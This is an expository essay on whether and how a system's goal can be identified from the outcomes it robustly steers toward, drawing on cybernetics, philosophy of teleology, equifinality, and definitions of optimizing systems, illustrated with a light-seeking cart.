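# Identifying an agent's goal from the outcomes it robustly steers toward

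## What does it mean to read a goal off outcomes?

A goal-directed system tends toward some outcome and adjusts its behaviour when something gets in the way. People, rats and bacteria are familiar examples, while thermostats, homing torpedoes and computer programs are disputed ones. An observer can ask a person what their goal is, but has to infer any goal of a bacterium or a torpedo from its behaviour and the results.

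People have long hoped to identify a system's goal from outcomes alone. In 1943, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* tied purpose to a final condition that behaviour reaches, and left out the object's inner structure. This approach lets us say what a torpedo is aimed at without first settling whether it has beliefs. But anything a system does has many results, and the system may be aiming at only one of them, or at none.

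### A cart and a lamp

An invented example helps define the terms. A small battery-powered cart with a light sensor on its front is in a room with one hot lamp on the floor. Wherever an experimenter puts the cart down, it drives about, turns, and ends up beside the lamp. If she puts a box in its path, it goes around the box.

The *state* of the cart and its room is everything about them that matters at one moment: position, heading, battery charge, temperature, and whether the lamp is on. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states in a single run. An *outcome* is a state, or a feature of a state, that a run leads to. A *perturbation* is a disturbance to the system or its surroundings during a run, such as the experimenter shoving the cart sideways. In an *intervention*, the experimenter deliberately changes one variable, or how it depends on others, to see what else changes. Swapping the hot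 lamp for an equally bright cool one is an intervention because it breaks the link between light and warmth.

Convergence doesn't require the cart to reach the lamp from every starting state. A cart shut in a cupboard, for example, stays there. The starting states from which the cart does reach the lamp make up its *basin*, $B$, and the states on which its runs converge make up the *target set*, $T$. Convergence means that a run from anywhere in $B$ ends in $T$, that $T$ is much smaller than $B$, and that the run still ends in $T$ after any perturbation that leaves the state inside $B$. Reaching the same end state from different starts and by different routes is called *equifinality*.

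A single run establishes very little about whether a system robustly steers toward an outcome. Samengo (2017) remarks in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* that a car that once travels from one place to another need not be a self-driving car. The observer has to vary the starting point and the traffic before concluding that it is. Even a thoroughly tested target set is only a candidate for a goal, since a marble in a bowl also has a basin and a target set.

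An analyst may want to say more than whether a state is in the set. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, higher for the outcomes that the system supposedly favours. It represents a hypothesis about what the system pursues, and it need not correspond to any quantity inside the system. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, recall the classical result that if $U$ captures a set of preferences, so does $aU + b$ for any positive $a$ and any $b$. Giving the cart 1 for ending near the lamp and 0 for ending elsewhere is therefore the same hypothesis as giving it 50 and 20. So if the analyst records only "near the lamp" or "not near the lamp", there are just three hypotheses: the cart favours being near, favours being away, or is indifferent.

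A *means* is an outcome that a system brings about only for the sake of something it leads to. A *side effect* is an outcome that reliably accompanies the pursuit of a goal, but the system does nothing in order to bring it about. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of both. A robot that fetches coffee gets hold of beans and runs the espresso machine. Both are means, because the robot could skip either step if its result were guaranteed. In the other example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. The loss of the car is a side effect, because a guarantee that it would burn anyway would have given Bob no reason to spare the garage, whereas a guaranteed payout would have.

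### Whether, how strongly, and which

"What is the cart's goal?" combines three questions: whether the cart has a goal, how strongly it pursues any goal it has, and which goal that is.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three tools for different questions. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for reconstructing a reward from observed behaviour, is used to infer which goal a system is optimising. The paper's own measure is of the extent to which the system can be seen as optimising a goal. A Bayesian approach discussed in the paper gives a probability that the system is an agent rather than a *device*, meaning a system that can be described directly by a rule from inputs to outputs ("turn toward the brighter side"), without mentioning a goal.

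Whether a system has a goal is a separate question from which goal fits its behaviour, and confusing the two causes trouble because some goal always fits. For any behaviour, one can write down a utility function that gives the top score to exactly that behaviour, so finding a utility function that fits is no evidence that the system has a goal. MacDermott and colleagues warn that every measure of goal-directedness needs some way to block this trivial result. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues give the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. No other shape would reduce the flow of water better, but the rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so they do not count it as an agent.

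An observer can also be sure that an agent has a goal without knowing what the goal is, as when someone watches a stranger sprint through a railway station, dodging luggage.

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree and break it down into at least two partly independent components. For example, one cart might find the lamp from every corner of the room but stall after the first shove, while another might recover from any shove but find the lamp only when it starts out facing it. The question of which cart pursues the lamp more strongly may have no single answer. Outcomes also depend on competence. A cart with flat tyres arrives less often, but that alone is a poor reason to say that it has less of a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise this objection to behavioural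 measures in general, distinguishing being optimised toward a goal from having the capacity to reach it.

### Wanting the lamp and ending up beside it

Suppose somebody answers that the cart wants the lamp. Taken literally, this is a strong claim, because it would require the cart to contain a representation of the lamp that steers it in combination with whatever information the cart has about the room.

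Abel and Ho describe goals as cognitive states that control rational behaviour and combine systematically with one another and with knowledge of the world. For example, a runner who wants to run the Boston marathon and also wants to avoid injury lengthens her practice runs gradually. If she learns that stretching prevents injuries, she starts to stretch. Animal psychologists test for something similar by changing what an action leads to. After a rat learns to find water in a maze, the experimenters move the water. If a rat with only a little training stops heading for the old spot, they take this as evidence that it represents a goal and isn't just following a habit.

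Once goals have content, it matters how an outcome is described. Ward and colleagues retell an old philosophical case in which Louis sets out to kill his uncle. On the way, he is so nervous that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted this death and caused it, but he did not intend it when he hit the man. Louis has two separate ideas of the same man, "my uncle" and "that pedestrian", and an observer who records only who died cannot tell which of them guided his driving.

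A content-free attribution leaves all of this out. It is only the claim that the cart's behaviour converges on these states, from this basin, despite these perturbations. Samengo defends a permissive version, in which any process that takes a broad set of initial states to a small final set can be ascribed a goal, and the goal is the restricted range of values that the variables end up with. Because the claim is about a set of states, it stays the same however the set is described. If the only lamp in the room is also the only wedding present there, a cart that converges on the lamp also converges on the wedding present, but this doesn't show whether the cart has any grasp of weddings or lamps.

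The two attributions also lead to different predictions. If the cart wants the lamp and has a record of where the lamp stands, it should head there when the lamp is off. The convergence claim gives no basis for predicting what the cart will do in a dark room until someone has tried it in one.

Some positions fall in between. *Where do goals come from?* (2014) adds an attitude to the target set, defining a goal as an equivalence set of world states (states that count as the same for the purpose at hand) that an agent desires to achieve by its own action. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama describe goals as transient attractors, temporary states toward which a system's movements settle. They also require the system to initiate an action in relation to the goal, to compensate for perturbations or switch strategies along the way, and to finish in a meaningful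 manner, whether by registering success, persisting or coherently giving up. The cart clearly compensates for perturbations, but we can't tell from where it parks whether it registers its arrival or just stops because the light is now equally bright on both sides.

*A Matter of Time* (2026) makes the general point that a system may compensate for perturbations and return to an attractor without any internal organisation that anticipates the future. That seems right, so robust convergence cannot by itself establish a goal in the demanding sense. It might still identify the right target. Someone who doesn't know how a homing torpedo works can learn which ship it is heading for, and that is enough for many purposes.

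### Four outcomes at once

At the end of every run, from every start in the basin and after every shove, the cart is near the lamp, its light sensor reads high, its chassis is warm, and its battery is lower than when the run began. Since all four outcomes are robust, we can't tell from robustness alone which one is the goal.

Any of the four outcomes could be the cart's goal. The builder may have wanted a cart that parks by lamps, in which case the high sensor reading is a means of finding the place. Or the cart may be built to maximise the reading, with being near the lamp as the means. It might also seek warmth and use light as a guide to where the warmth is. Even draining the battery could be the goal. Driving in circles would drain it just as well, but the cart never does that, and a machine built to drain batteries could have a light sensor. These goals correspond to four different utility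 functions, but every finished run produced all four outcomes, so the runs show only that the cart reliably brings them about together. We can't tell which outcomes are goals, means or side effects until someone runs experiments in which they no longer all occur together.

An analyst who goes by outcomes can fail in three ways, and the cart makes it easy to see how.

An observer who infers goals from outcomes may mistake side effects for goals. If a cart steers toward light and gets warm as a result, warmth is a side effect, not its goal. Likewise, if Bob starts a fire that burns a garage and Alice's car, a record of what burned would list both without showing which, if either, he meant to burn.

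She may miss goals that the system never reaches. If the lamp is behind a sheet of glass, the cart ends every run pressed against the glass, and its target set becomes a strip of floor beside it. Ward and colleagues describe a robotic surgeon that operates on a patient who has a low chance of surviving the operation and no chance without it. Over many such patients, death would be by far the most common outcome, even though the surgeon is trying to prevent it. In other cases, no outcome stands out. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a version of the standard mouse-and-cheese example in which the mouse searches a grid that contains no cheese. Every route does equally well there, so searching for cheese looks just like wandering about. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their own measure captures the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, so a lack of evidence doesn't show that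 the system has no goal.

Finally, she may report a goal that depends on how she divided up the outcomes. Suppose she records the cart's final position to the nearest metre, and every run ends in the same place. If she records it to the nearest millimetre, fifty runs end in fifty places and the convergence seems to vanish. If she records only whether the cart is still in the room, every run converges on "in the room", but the same is true of the furniture. Grouping detailed states into classes that count as the same outcome is called *coarse-graining*, and the analyst has to choose how coarse the classes are. Her choice of variables matters as much. An analyst who never thought to measure temperature could not have listed warmth as a candidate goal. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse is after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and they conclude that goal-directedness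 cannot claim to be an objective measure. Their conclusion is stronger than the example alone supports, because some of these descriptions predict different behaviour. One can swap the cheese for another piece and see whether the mouse still comes. But somebody has to think of the swap and decide what counts as another piece of the same thing. These decisions belong to the *analyst's concepts*, the variables, categories and judgements of similarity that an observer brings. Repeating the old runs will not expose a bad choice among them, because the analyst sorts each new run into the same categories.

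## What did the cyberneticians propose, and what did their critics answer?

The proposal to define purpose by a final condition grew out of a weapons project. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would use an aircraft's tracked path to calculate where it would be when a shell arrived. The predictor did not succeed, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between the present state and an intended one. He and Bigelow set out this idea in the 1943 paper they wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. It became central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

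### Outputs, inputs and a final condition

Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed to study any object from the outside. Its output is any change it produces in its surroundings, and its input is any outside event that modifies it. The observer examines the output and how it relates to the input, and ignores what the object is made of and how its parts fit together. The same terms can then describe a cat and a torpedo, even though they have almost nothing in common inside.

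The cyberneticians defined behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. That covers nearly everything, so they narrowed it with a series of divisions that amount to four questions. An observer asks each question after the first only if the answer to the previous one was yes.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy for its output? | Active: a torpedo under way | Passive: a thrown stone, a soaring bird |
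| Can an observer interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal? | Purposeful: a torpedo seeking its target | Purposeless: a running clock |
| Do signals from the goal modify the behaviour while it is under way? | Feedback: a person carrying a glass to the mouth | Non-feedback: a snake's strike |
| Does the object extrapolate the goal's path? | Predictive: a cat chasing a mouse | Non-predictive: an amoeba following a source |

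Prediction comes in degrees. The cat anticipates only the mouse's path, while someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to anticipate the paths of both the target and the stone. Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that each of these divisions arbitrarily picks out one feature that interested them, and that other classifications were possible.

Most of the later argument has been about the second question. The cyberneticians defined behaviour as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. They defined a goal as a final condition in which the object has a "definite correlation", in time or space, with some other object or event. For the cart in the earlier example, that condition would be standing beside the lamp.

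The cyberneticians held that only some machines are purposeful. Engineers design a roulette wheel to behave without purpose. A clock serves its maker's purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement isn't directed toward any specific final condition. People can aim a gun or fire it at random, so reaching a target is not part of how the gun itself works. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism, however, is purposeful in its own right.

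These cases show that a final condition has to be more than the last thing that happens. In an essay on the cybernetic idea of an inner goal, *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról*, Rózsahegyi (1969) considers a wall clock that has stopped at eleven. The definite position of its hands is irrelevant to understanding how the clock ran. The test seems to be whether the behaviour depends on the thing it ends up related to, which an observer can check without looking inside the system. If the target moves after launch, the torpedo changes course, whereas a bullet carries on to where the target was.

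### Negative feedback and overshoot

The torpedo can change course because it uses *negative feedback*. Engineers also use "feedback" for any arrangement that returns some of a machine's output as input. The feedback is positive if the returned signal has the same sign as the original input and so adds to it. Rosenblueth and colleagues used "negative feedback" for something narrower, in which the remaining error relative to a goal controls the behaviour and reduces outputs that would otherwise overshoot the goal.

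A toilet tank is a simple example of negative feedback. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of the book *The Things We Do*, describes how it works. When a flush lowers the water, the float drops and opens a valve. Water flows in and lifts the float until the valve closes. The same loop restores the level if someone presses the lever briefly and lets out only a little water. A tank with positive feedback would let in more water when it was already too full.

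Steering works in the same way, except that the error has a direction. Suppose the cart points 10 degrees to the left of the lamp. It compares the light on its two sides, turns to the right, and compares again. If $e_n$ is the error after $n$ corrections and each correction is $g$ times the current error, then

$$e_{n+1} = e_n - g\,e_n = (1-g)\,e_n.$$

With $g = 0.5$, the errors shrink from 10 degrees to 5 to 2.5, and the cart settles on the lamp. With $g = 1.5$, the cart overshoots to 5 degrees on the other side, then to 2.5 degrees on the first side, and still settles. With $g = 2.5$, the errors are 10, −15, 22.5 and −33.75. Each overshoot leads to a larger correction, so the cart swings more and more widely around the lamp and never settles on it. In this simple model, the cart settles only if $g$ is between 0 and 2.

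A delay can cause the same problem. If the cart acts on readings half a swing old, it corrects for an error to the left when it is already off to the right, and the correction pushes it further right. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe this as feedback that becomes positive at certain frequencies of oscillation because it lacks adequate damping.

They saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull. Such a patient shows no obvious motor disturbance at rest. But when he tries to carry a glass of water from a table to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. This so closely resembled the behavior of an undamped machine that they suggested the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

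This patient is also a problem for their definition. His behaviour has a purpose, but they say he will not fulfil it, so the final condition that makes the behaviour purposeful never occurs. An observer who recorded only how the trials ended would write down that the water spilt. Rosenblueth and colleagues knew the purpose because the examiner had asked the patient to drink.

### Interpretation or physiological fact?

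The phrase "may be interpreted" makes it sound as if the observer supplies the purpose. Rosenblueth and colleagues conceded that the definition was vague and even "operationally largely meaningless", but they kept the concept because they found it useful. They also said that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact, not a matter of arbitrary interpretation. When we decide to lift a glass, we select a purpose, and the muscles then contract without our choosing the sequence. An experimenter who electrically stimulates the motor cortex can make an arm move, but on their account this activates only the output pathways, not a purpose.

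These two claims are hard to combine. If a physiological fact distinguishes a willed movement from a stimulated one, then two movements could look the same from outside even though only one is purposeful. The method leaves out the inside of the object, so it could not tell them apart. A defender could answer that the movements would look different under perturbation, because a thirsty person moves the glass around an obstacle and a stimulated arm presumably doesn't. That seems like the right answer for someone who wants to keep the method, but it takes the response to the obstacle as the evidence for purpose and no longer relies on physiology.

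Rosenblueth and colleagues write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, because some signals from the goal are necessary at some time to direct it. Yet they also divide purposeful behaviour into a class with feedback and a class without. Their examples without feedback are a snake striking at a frog, which moves too fast for its eyes to correct the strike, and a machine set to hit a luminous object although it is insensitive to light.

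One could reconcile the two statements for the snake by taking "at some time" to include the moment of aiming, since it sees the frog before it strikes. This doesn't work for the machine, because it never receives any signal from its target. Whoever set the machine did the aiming, so it is very similar to the gun, which they had refused to call purposeful. Near the end of the paper, they apply the word "teleological" only to behaviour controlled by feedback. That position is more consistent, though it makes the snake's strike purposeful but not teleological.

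### The exchange with Taylor

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, criticized the paper in *Philosophy of Science* in October 1950. The journal also printed a reply from Rosenblueth and Wiener and a rejoinder from Taylor that month.

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected to the 1943 paper's definitions. If behaviour is any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings, then a static object shows behaviour whenever the things around it move. The paper also defines a goal in terms of "correlation" without defining that word. Taylor took it in its ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship. That sense rules out very little, because a stone that rolls down a hill also ends up in a definite spatial relation to the hill.

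Taylor also restated the definition of negative feedback. An object is under its control when the effects of the object's behaviour act back on the object to oppose whatever it is doing. In 1943, Rosenblueth and colleagues had defined feedback by the error relative to a goal, so an observer would need to know the goal before she could recognise the feedback. Taylor's definition doesn't mention a goal, so the observer would still have to work out which state is the goal. She could look for the state at which the opposition dies away, but she would also find such states in things that nobody calls purposeful. In one of the standard cases, which Tugby's *Teleology* traces to Taylor's paper, a gust of wind disturbs a pendulum, and the pendulum returns to its lowest point through smaller and smaller swings.

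More generally, Taylor doubted that anyone could identify an inanimate object's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor emphatically objected to almost everything in their earlier paper. Their reply includes a thought experiment, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, about a car that follows a man down a road in order to run him over. They ask what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a human driver. The question is a good one, because the man would have to dodge in the same way in either case. But they describe the car as having "the clear purpose" of running him down, and Taylor could reply that we find the purpose clear because we know what drivers are like.

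The reply also gives a way to test for goals. As Tugby (2024) presents the idea in *The property of goal-directedness*, the observer guesses at a goal, puts the system in different situations, and checks whether its behaviour changes so that it still reaches that goal. If it does, she has initial evidence and can test further. This procedure gives no special weight to the designer's intentions. Tugby cites their example of a weapon that is organised so that it kills innocent people, contrary to what its designer intended.

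The cyberneticians accepted that purposefulness comes in degrees, and they seem to have been willing to attribute some of it even to very simple objects. Tugby notes that they count a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as purposeful. In 1943, their example of a purposeless object was an ordinary roulette wheel, so adding a weight makes the difference. He suspects that they would also have counted a ball in a bowl as purposeful.

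In his rejoinder, Taylor said that the cyberneticians' reply had clarified their position and resolved some of his difficulties, but that fundamental questions remained. He accepted their criticism that he had not given his own account of purpose, and he now gave one in terms of beliefs and desires. He used both terms broadly, so that a man whose chair collapses under him counts as having believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. Taylor also pointed out that we can know what we are trying to do without inferring it from our own behaviour.

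This dispute is partly about what the word "purpose" should mean. If it requires beliefs and desires, then neither the torpedo nor a compass has a purpose, however reliably the compass returns to north. A looser definition requires only a tendency to reach the same state under varied conditions, which gives both of them purposes, and the pendulum too. Someone could accept this result and add that the compass and pendulum have much less purpose than the torpedo. Bedau argues in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that the looser definition is too broad, because so many systems return to an equilibrium that the concept would no longer distinguish anything. He also rejects the idea that an equilibrium becomes a goal when people take an interest in it. Someone may care a great deal whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl, but this doesn't give the marble a goal, and undiscovered forms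 of life presumably have goals that interest nobody.

I think Bedau's remark about defective systems matters more for this report's question. A malfunctioning system may keep returning to the wrong state, and that state would be its goal by the behavioural test.

### Scheffler's cat

A defective system may never reach its goal, a problem that the philosopher Israel Scheffler pressed hardest. He published *Thoughts on teleology* at the end of the 1950s and returned to the subject in *The Anatomy of Inquiry* (1963). The arguments and the cat example below come from the 1963 book.

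One of his difficulties concerns goals whose object doesn't exist. As Rózsahegyi reports the argument, purposeful behaviour is supposed to rely on signals from the goal while the behaviour is going on. The final condition lies in the future, so it can't be sending signals now. The goal must therefore be an object that exists throughout, such as the ship a torpedo is chasing. Rosenblueth and Wiener's examples fit this reading, since they say that a sound-seeking torpedo's goal is the source of the sound and a mechanical dog's goal is the rabbit. But then a cat waiting at an empty mousehole has no goal, because there is no mouse to send it signals.

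Naming an object also leaves out part of the goal. Rosenblueth and Wiener allowed that a light-sensitive machine might have the goal of seeking light or avoiding it. Rózsahegyi points out that the object is the same in both cases, and concludes that the goal must be a relation between the machine and the object. The machine's inner structure determines which relation the signals lead to.

Another response is to define the goal in terms of what the system senses. Powers (1978), in *Analysis of Purposive Systems*, argues that a natural control system can be organised only around the effects that reach its own inputs, since nothing else can matter to it. On this view, the cat needs only the smell of a mouse, and the torpedo steers by the sound it receives, so a decoy that made the same sound would serve equally well. This deals with the missing mouse, but it makes the goal harder to identify,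 because an observer sees ships and mice and may not be measuring the pattern of input that is now the goal.

The other difficulty Scheffler raises is that the same behaviour fits several goals. Suppose the cat crouches at the hole and nothing comes out. Tugby, following Scheffler, asks what basis we would have for saying that it is trying to catch a mouse and not a bird. An observer can at least start from the outcome when a system succeeds, but here she has only the crouching, which is compatible with an indefinite number of goals.

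### What would have happened otherwise

The obvious reply is that the cat would have chased a mouse if one had appeared. This drops the idea that the outcomes a system actually reaches are enough to identify its goal, but it still relies only on outward behaviour, and someone can test it by releasing a mouse and watching.

Scheffler answered that the cat would also have gone after a bowl of cream. The test therefore shows that the cat is disposed to pursue both, but not which one it was crouching for. An experimenter might do better by changing something that affects only one of the two. If the cat leaves once it sees someone block the hole, that is evidence that it was crouching for the mouse.

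There are also cases in which the cat has the goal but the prediction fails. Tugby shows that they parallel cases in the debate about dispositions, which are properties such as fragility or being electrically live. A wire is live, roughly, if current would flow when a conductor touched it. But suppose a machine cuts the power at the instant of contact. The wire is live until then, yet no current would flow. In Tugby's version for goals, the cat's owner offers it salmon just as the mouse appears, and the cat loses interest in the mouse.

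The philosopher David Lewis repaired the account of dispositions by adding that the object must keep the relevant internal property for long enough. The cat, for example, would have to keep certain psychological and physical properties while the mouse is there. This solves the problem with the salmon, but the observer now has to know which properties to hold fixed, and she can't learn this from the outcomes.

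Other cases remain a problem after the repair. A bird of prey might be trying to kill but regularly miss because odd shadows in its surroundings put it off, even though nothing inside the bird has changed. Or it might systematically wound its prey without killing it, an example that Tugby takes from Ehring. The bird would then behave, in both actual and imagined cases, as if wounding were its goal.

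Adding that the bird would succeed if there were no obstacles requires a definition of "obstacle", which is hard to give. A complete list would be endless. If an obstacle is instead whatever stops the outcome from occurring, the claim is only that the outcome would occur unless something stopped it, which is true of every outcome.

The cerebellar patient is a harder case because his obstacle is inside him. He would have drunk the water if his cerebellum had been healthy, and the cart with $g = 2.5$ would reach the lamp if someone reduced $g$ to 0.5. Both claims seem relevant to what the patient and the cart are trying to do. But if an analyst may alter the system as well as its surroundings, she can get almost any outcome. Swapping the cart's two sensor wires might make it steer away from the lamp, but nobody would conclude that it had been trying to avoid the lamp before the swap. The analyst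 therefore has to distinguish alterations that repair a system's pursuit of its goal from those that give it a different goal.

Tugby doesn't claim to have proved that no definition of this kind can work. He suggests treating goal-directedness as a real property that explains what a system would do but is distinct from it. An experimenter can still treat behaviour as evidence of a goal, much as a doctor can use a rash to diagnose measles without defining measles as a rash. The doctor can also allow for patients who have one without the other, but she relies on knowing something about measles besides the rash.

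### Looking inside, or looking back

Someone might get that further knowledge by looking inside the system. Tugby associates Adams and Faber with the view that a goal-directed system always contains a representation of its goal, and that this representation fixes the goal even if the system never reaches it. For example, if a thermostat is set to 20 degrees in a house with a broken boiler, the room may stay at 12 degrees, but one can tell from its setting what temperature the thermostat would have maintained.

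Tugby objects that simple systems don't seem to have representations in any literal sense. One reply is to require only that some part of the system sets the value against which it measures error. But an observer still has to find that part and work out what its positions mean. For an unfamiliar thermostat, the natural way to do this is to turn the dial and see where the temperature settles when the boiler works. So outcomes remain useful as evidence about the mechanism. But anyone who gives this reply concedes that outcomes don't constitute the goal, and that the observer must study the internal organisation that Rosenblueth and colleagues had set aside.

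We can also use a system's history to identify its goal. If this cat has crouched at many holes before and caught mice at some of them, those successes help us interpret today's failure. Scheffler recognised that behavioural accounts ascribe goals from similar past behaviour. This works reasonably well for an occasional failure, but not for a system that has always failed. It also requires someone to judge which past behaviour was similar enough to count.

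On a more ambitious appeal to history, a system's origin fixes its goal. Hearts beat because natural selection favoured hearts that did, and a torpedo seeks ships because engineers built it to. This would allow a system to have a goal it never reaches, and it would explain why a defective system isn't aiming at the result its defect produces. Rózsahegyi takes this view of machines, arguing that we can't explain what an automaton's goal is without referring to the people who made it.

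Appealing to a designed system's origin explains one purpose by another, since it relies on the designer's intentions. It also gives the wrong answer when a machine pursues something its designer never intended, like the weapon in Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply. Appealing to natural selection avoids relying on intentions, but it has the same consequence for an observer. If origins fix goals, two carts could have identical parts and behave identically in every test, yet have different goals because one was built in a workshop and the other was assembled by accident from spare parts, and an observer could not tell which was which by experimenting on them.

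## How is a convergent set of outcomes found?

An observer who knows nothing about a system's origin or inner workings can still run it many times and see where it ends up. Hans Driesch did this with sea urchin embryos in the 1890s, half a century before the cyberneticians wrote about torpedoes. He found that a normal sea urchin could develop from a whole egg, from either half of a divided egg, or from two eggs fused together. Physics seemed to imply that different starts lead to different ends, so Driesch supposed that a soul-like factor with foresight of the finished animal guides development.

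### Growth toward a steady state

The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy established the word "equifinality" in systems theory; Rosenblueth and colleagues had not used it in 1943. He wanted to explain Driesch's results without appealing to a soul. In *General System Theory* (1968), he argues that Driesch's puzzle arises only if we think of an embryo as a closed system, isolated from its surroundings. In a sealed flask, the final amount of each chemical depends on how much went in. But an organism is an open system, which constantly takes in matter and gives it off. If an open system settles into a steady state, that state depends on the rates of its processes and not on where it started.

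His equation for growth shows how this works. An animal of weight $w$ builds up tissue in proportion to a surface area, such as that of its gut, and breaks tissue down in proportion to its weight. If the animal keeps its shape as it grows, surface area is proportional to $w^{2/3}$, so

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = a\,w^{2/3} - k\,w.$$

Growth stops when the two terms are equal, which happens at $w^* = (a/k)^3$. If $a = 6$ and $k = 1$, the final weight is 216. An animal that weighs 125 gains 150 and loses 125 per unit of time, so it grows. An animal that weighs 343 gains 294 and loses 343, so it shrinks. The final weight $w^*$ does not depend on the starting weight. Von Bertalanffy also reports an experiment in which a vitamin deficiency stopped the growth of young rats at 50 days. After returning to a normal diet, they reached the normal final weight, although their growth followed an abnormal course.

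This answers Driesch, because the equation does not include 216 as a target. It also weakens the case for treating equifinality as a sign of a goal, because no part of the animal has to compare its weight with a target. Von Bertalanffy regarded feedback as a special arrangement that requires a sensor, a control centre and something to act on the centre's signals. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Equifinality*, he thought equifinality could distinguish organisms from physical devices, but computer models of such behaviour have since blurred the distinction.

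### Directive correlation, plasticity and persistence

Three philosophers tried to define more exactly what kind of convergence makes behaviour goal-directed. They all had to avoid the suspicion that teleology means believing that future events are "active agents in their own realization". *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* quotes this phrase from Ernest Nagel. In each of their definitions, causes come before their effects.

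Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) defines *directive correlation*. Consider a gunner tracking an aircraft. Let $C$ be the aircraft's course when tracking begins, $E$ its position and motion when the gun fires, $R$ the gun's aim at that same moment, and $G$ a later hit. The aim is directively correlated with the aircraft, with respect to a hit, if two conditions hold:

- Varying $C$ within some range changes both $E$ and $R$.
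- Each resulting pair of $E$ and $R$ leads to $G$, and no mismatched pair does.

An observer could check the second condition by reusing the aim from one run in another. If the shell still hits, the gunner's adjustments did not produce the hits.

R. B. Braithwaite made *plasticity* the mark of goal-directed behaviour. He held the system's initial state fixed and considered all the circumstances in which the resulting chain of events would reach the goal. He called this set of circumstances the variancy. Behaviour is plastic if the variancy has more than one member, and more plastic as the variancy grows. In terms of the basin $B$, if $s$ is the system's own initial state and $e$ is the state of its surroundings, the variancy is

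$$V(s) = \{e : (s, e) \in B\}.$$

This definition does not specify how the system reaches the goal. In *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, Kodaj even uses plasticity to construct a kind of teleology that most physicalists would deny exists.

Nagel used two conditions, *plasticity* and *persistence*. Plasticity means that the system can reach the goal by alternative paths or from different starting positions. Persistence means that changes in the system compensate for disturbances that would otherwise prevent it from reaching the goal. Lee and McShea illustrate persistence with a homing torpedo that follows the sounds of a passing pod of whales, then turns back toward its target ship when the whales are gone. Nagel also cared about how the compensation happens. When the ship moves, the angle of the sound changes, and several parts of the torpedo respond to one another until the rudder turns.

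The three definitions classify death differently. Every organism dies, from any starting state and by countless routes, so death has the largest possible variancy, and Braithwaite's condition alone would make it a goal. Sommerhoff's excludes it, since mismatched responses lead to death at least as reliably as matched ones. Nagel's persistence condition also excludes it. If a drug cures a patient's pneumonia, nothing in her body changes to make up for the missed death. She dies of something else decades later, but the cure did not cause that illness.

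### From a definition to a procedure

A more recent definition drops the requirement of compensating parts and depends only on where a system goes. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move toward a small target set from any state in a larger basin, despite perturbations along the way. Flint notes that this is very close to what mathematicians call a dynamical system with an attractor. The definition suggests a procedure, though each step can go wrong: choosing the system, varying its starting state, disturbing it on the way, recording where it ends, and comparing the sizes of the target set and the basin.

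*Choosing the system.* Flint includes in the system everything that takes part. For the cart from the first section, that means the cart, the room and the lamp. The target set therefore belongs to all three together, which is a drawback for someone who wants to know the cart's goal. Flint discusses Daniel Filan's puzzle about whether a person's liver has the goal of making money, given that the person is working to make money and could not do so without it. Flint answers that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that the question of which part does the optimizing often has no answer. A robot that moves a vase is separable from the vase, but a growing tree can't be divided into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. To attribute the convergence to the cart, an experimenter needs a further comparison, such as putting an inert box in its place and finding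 that the box stays where she put it.

*Varying the starts.* One of Flint's examples is a short program that computes the square root of two. It begins with a guess $x$ and repeatedly replaces it with

$$x - 0.001 \times 4x(x^2 - 2),$$

which moves $x$ down the slope of the function $(x^2-2)^2$. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program carries on from the new value and still arrives at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change.

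The program does not reach 1.414 from every starting number, although Flint says the first guess can be any number. Starting at 1 or 10 leads to 1.414, but starting at −1 leads to −1.414, where the function has a second minimum. At exactly 0 the slope is zero, so the program stops at once with the wrong answer. Starting at 30, it jumps to about −78, then to about 1,800, and the numbers grow without limit. The basin is wide, but an analyst who tested only numbers between 1 and 10 would greatly overestimate its size.

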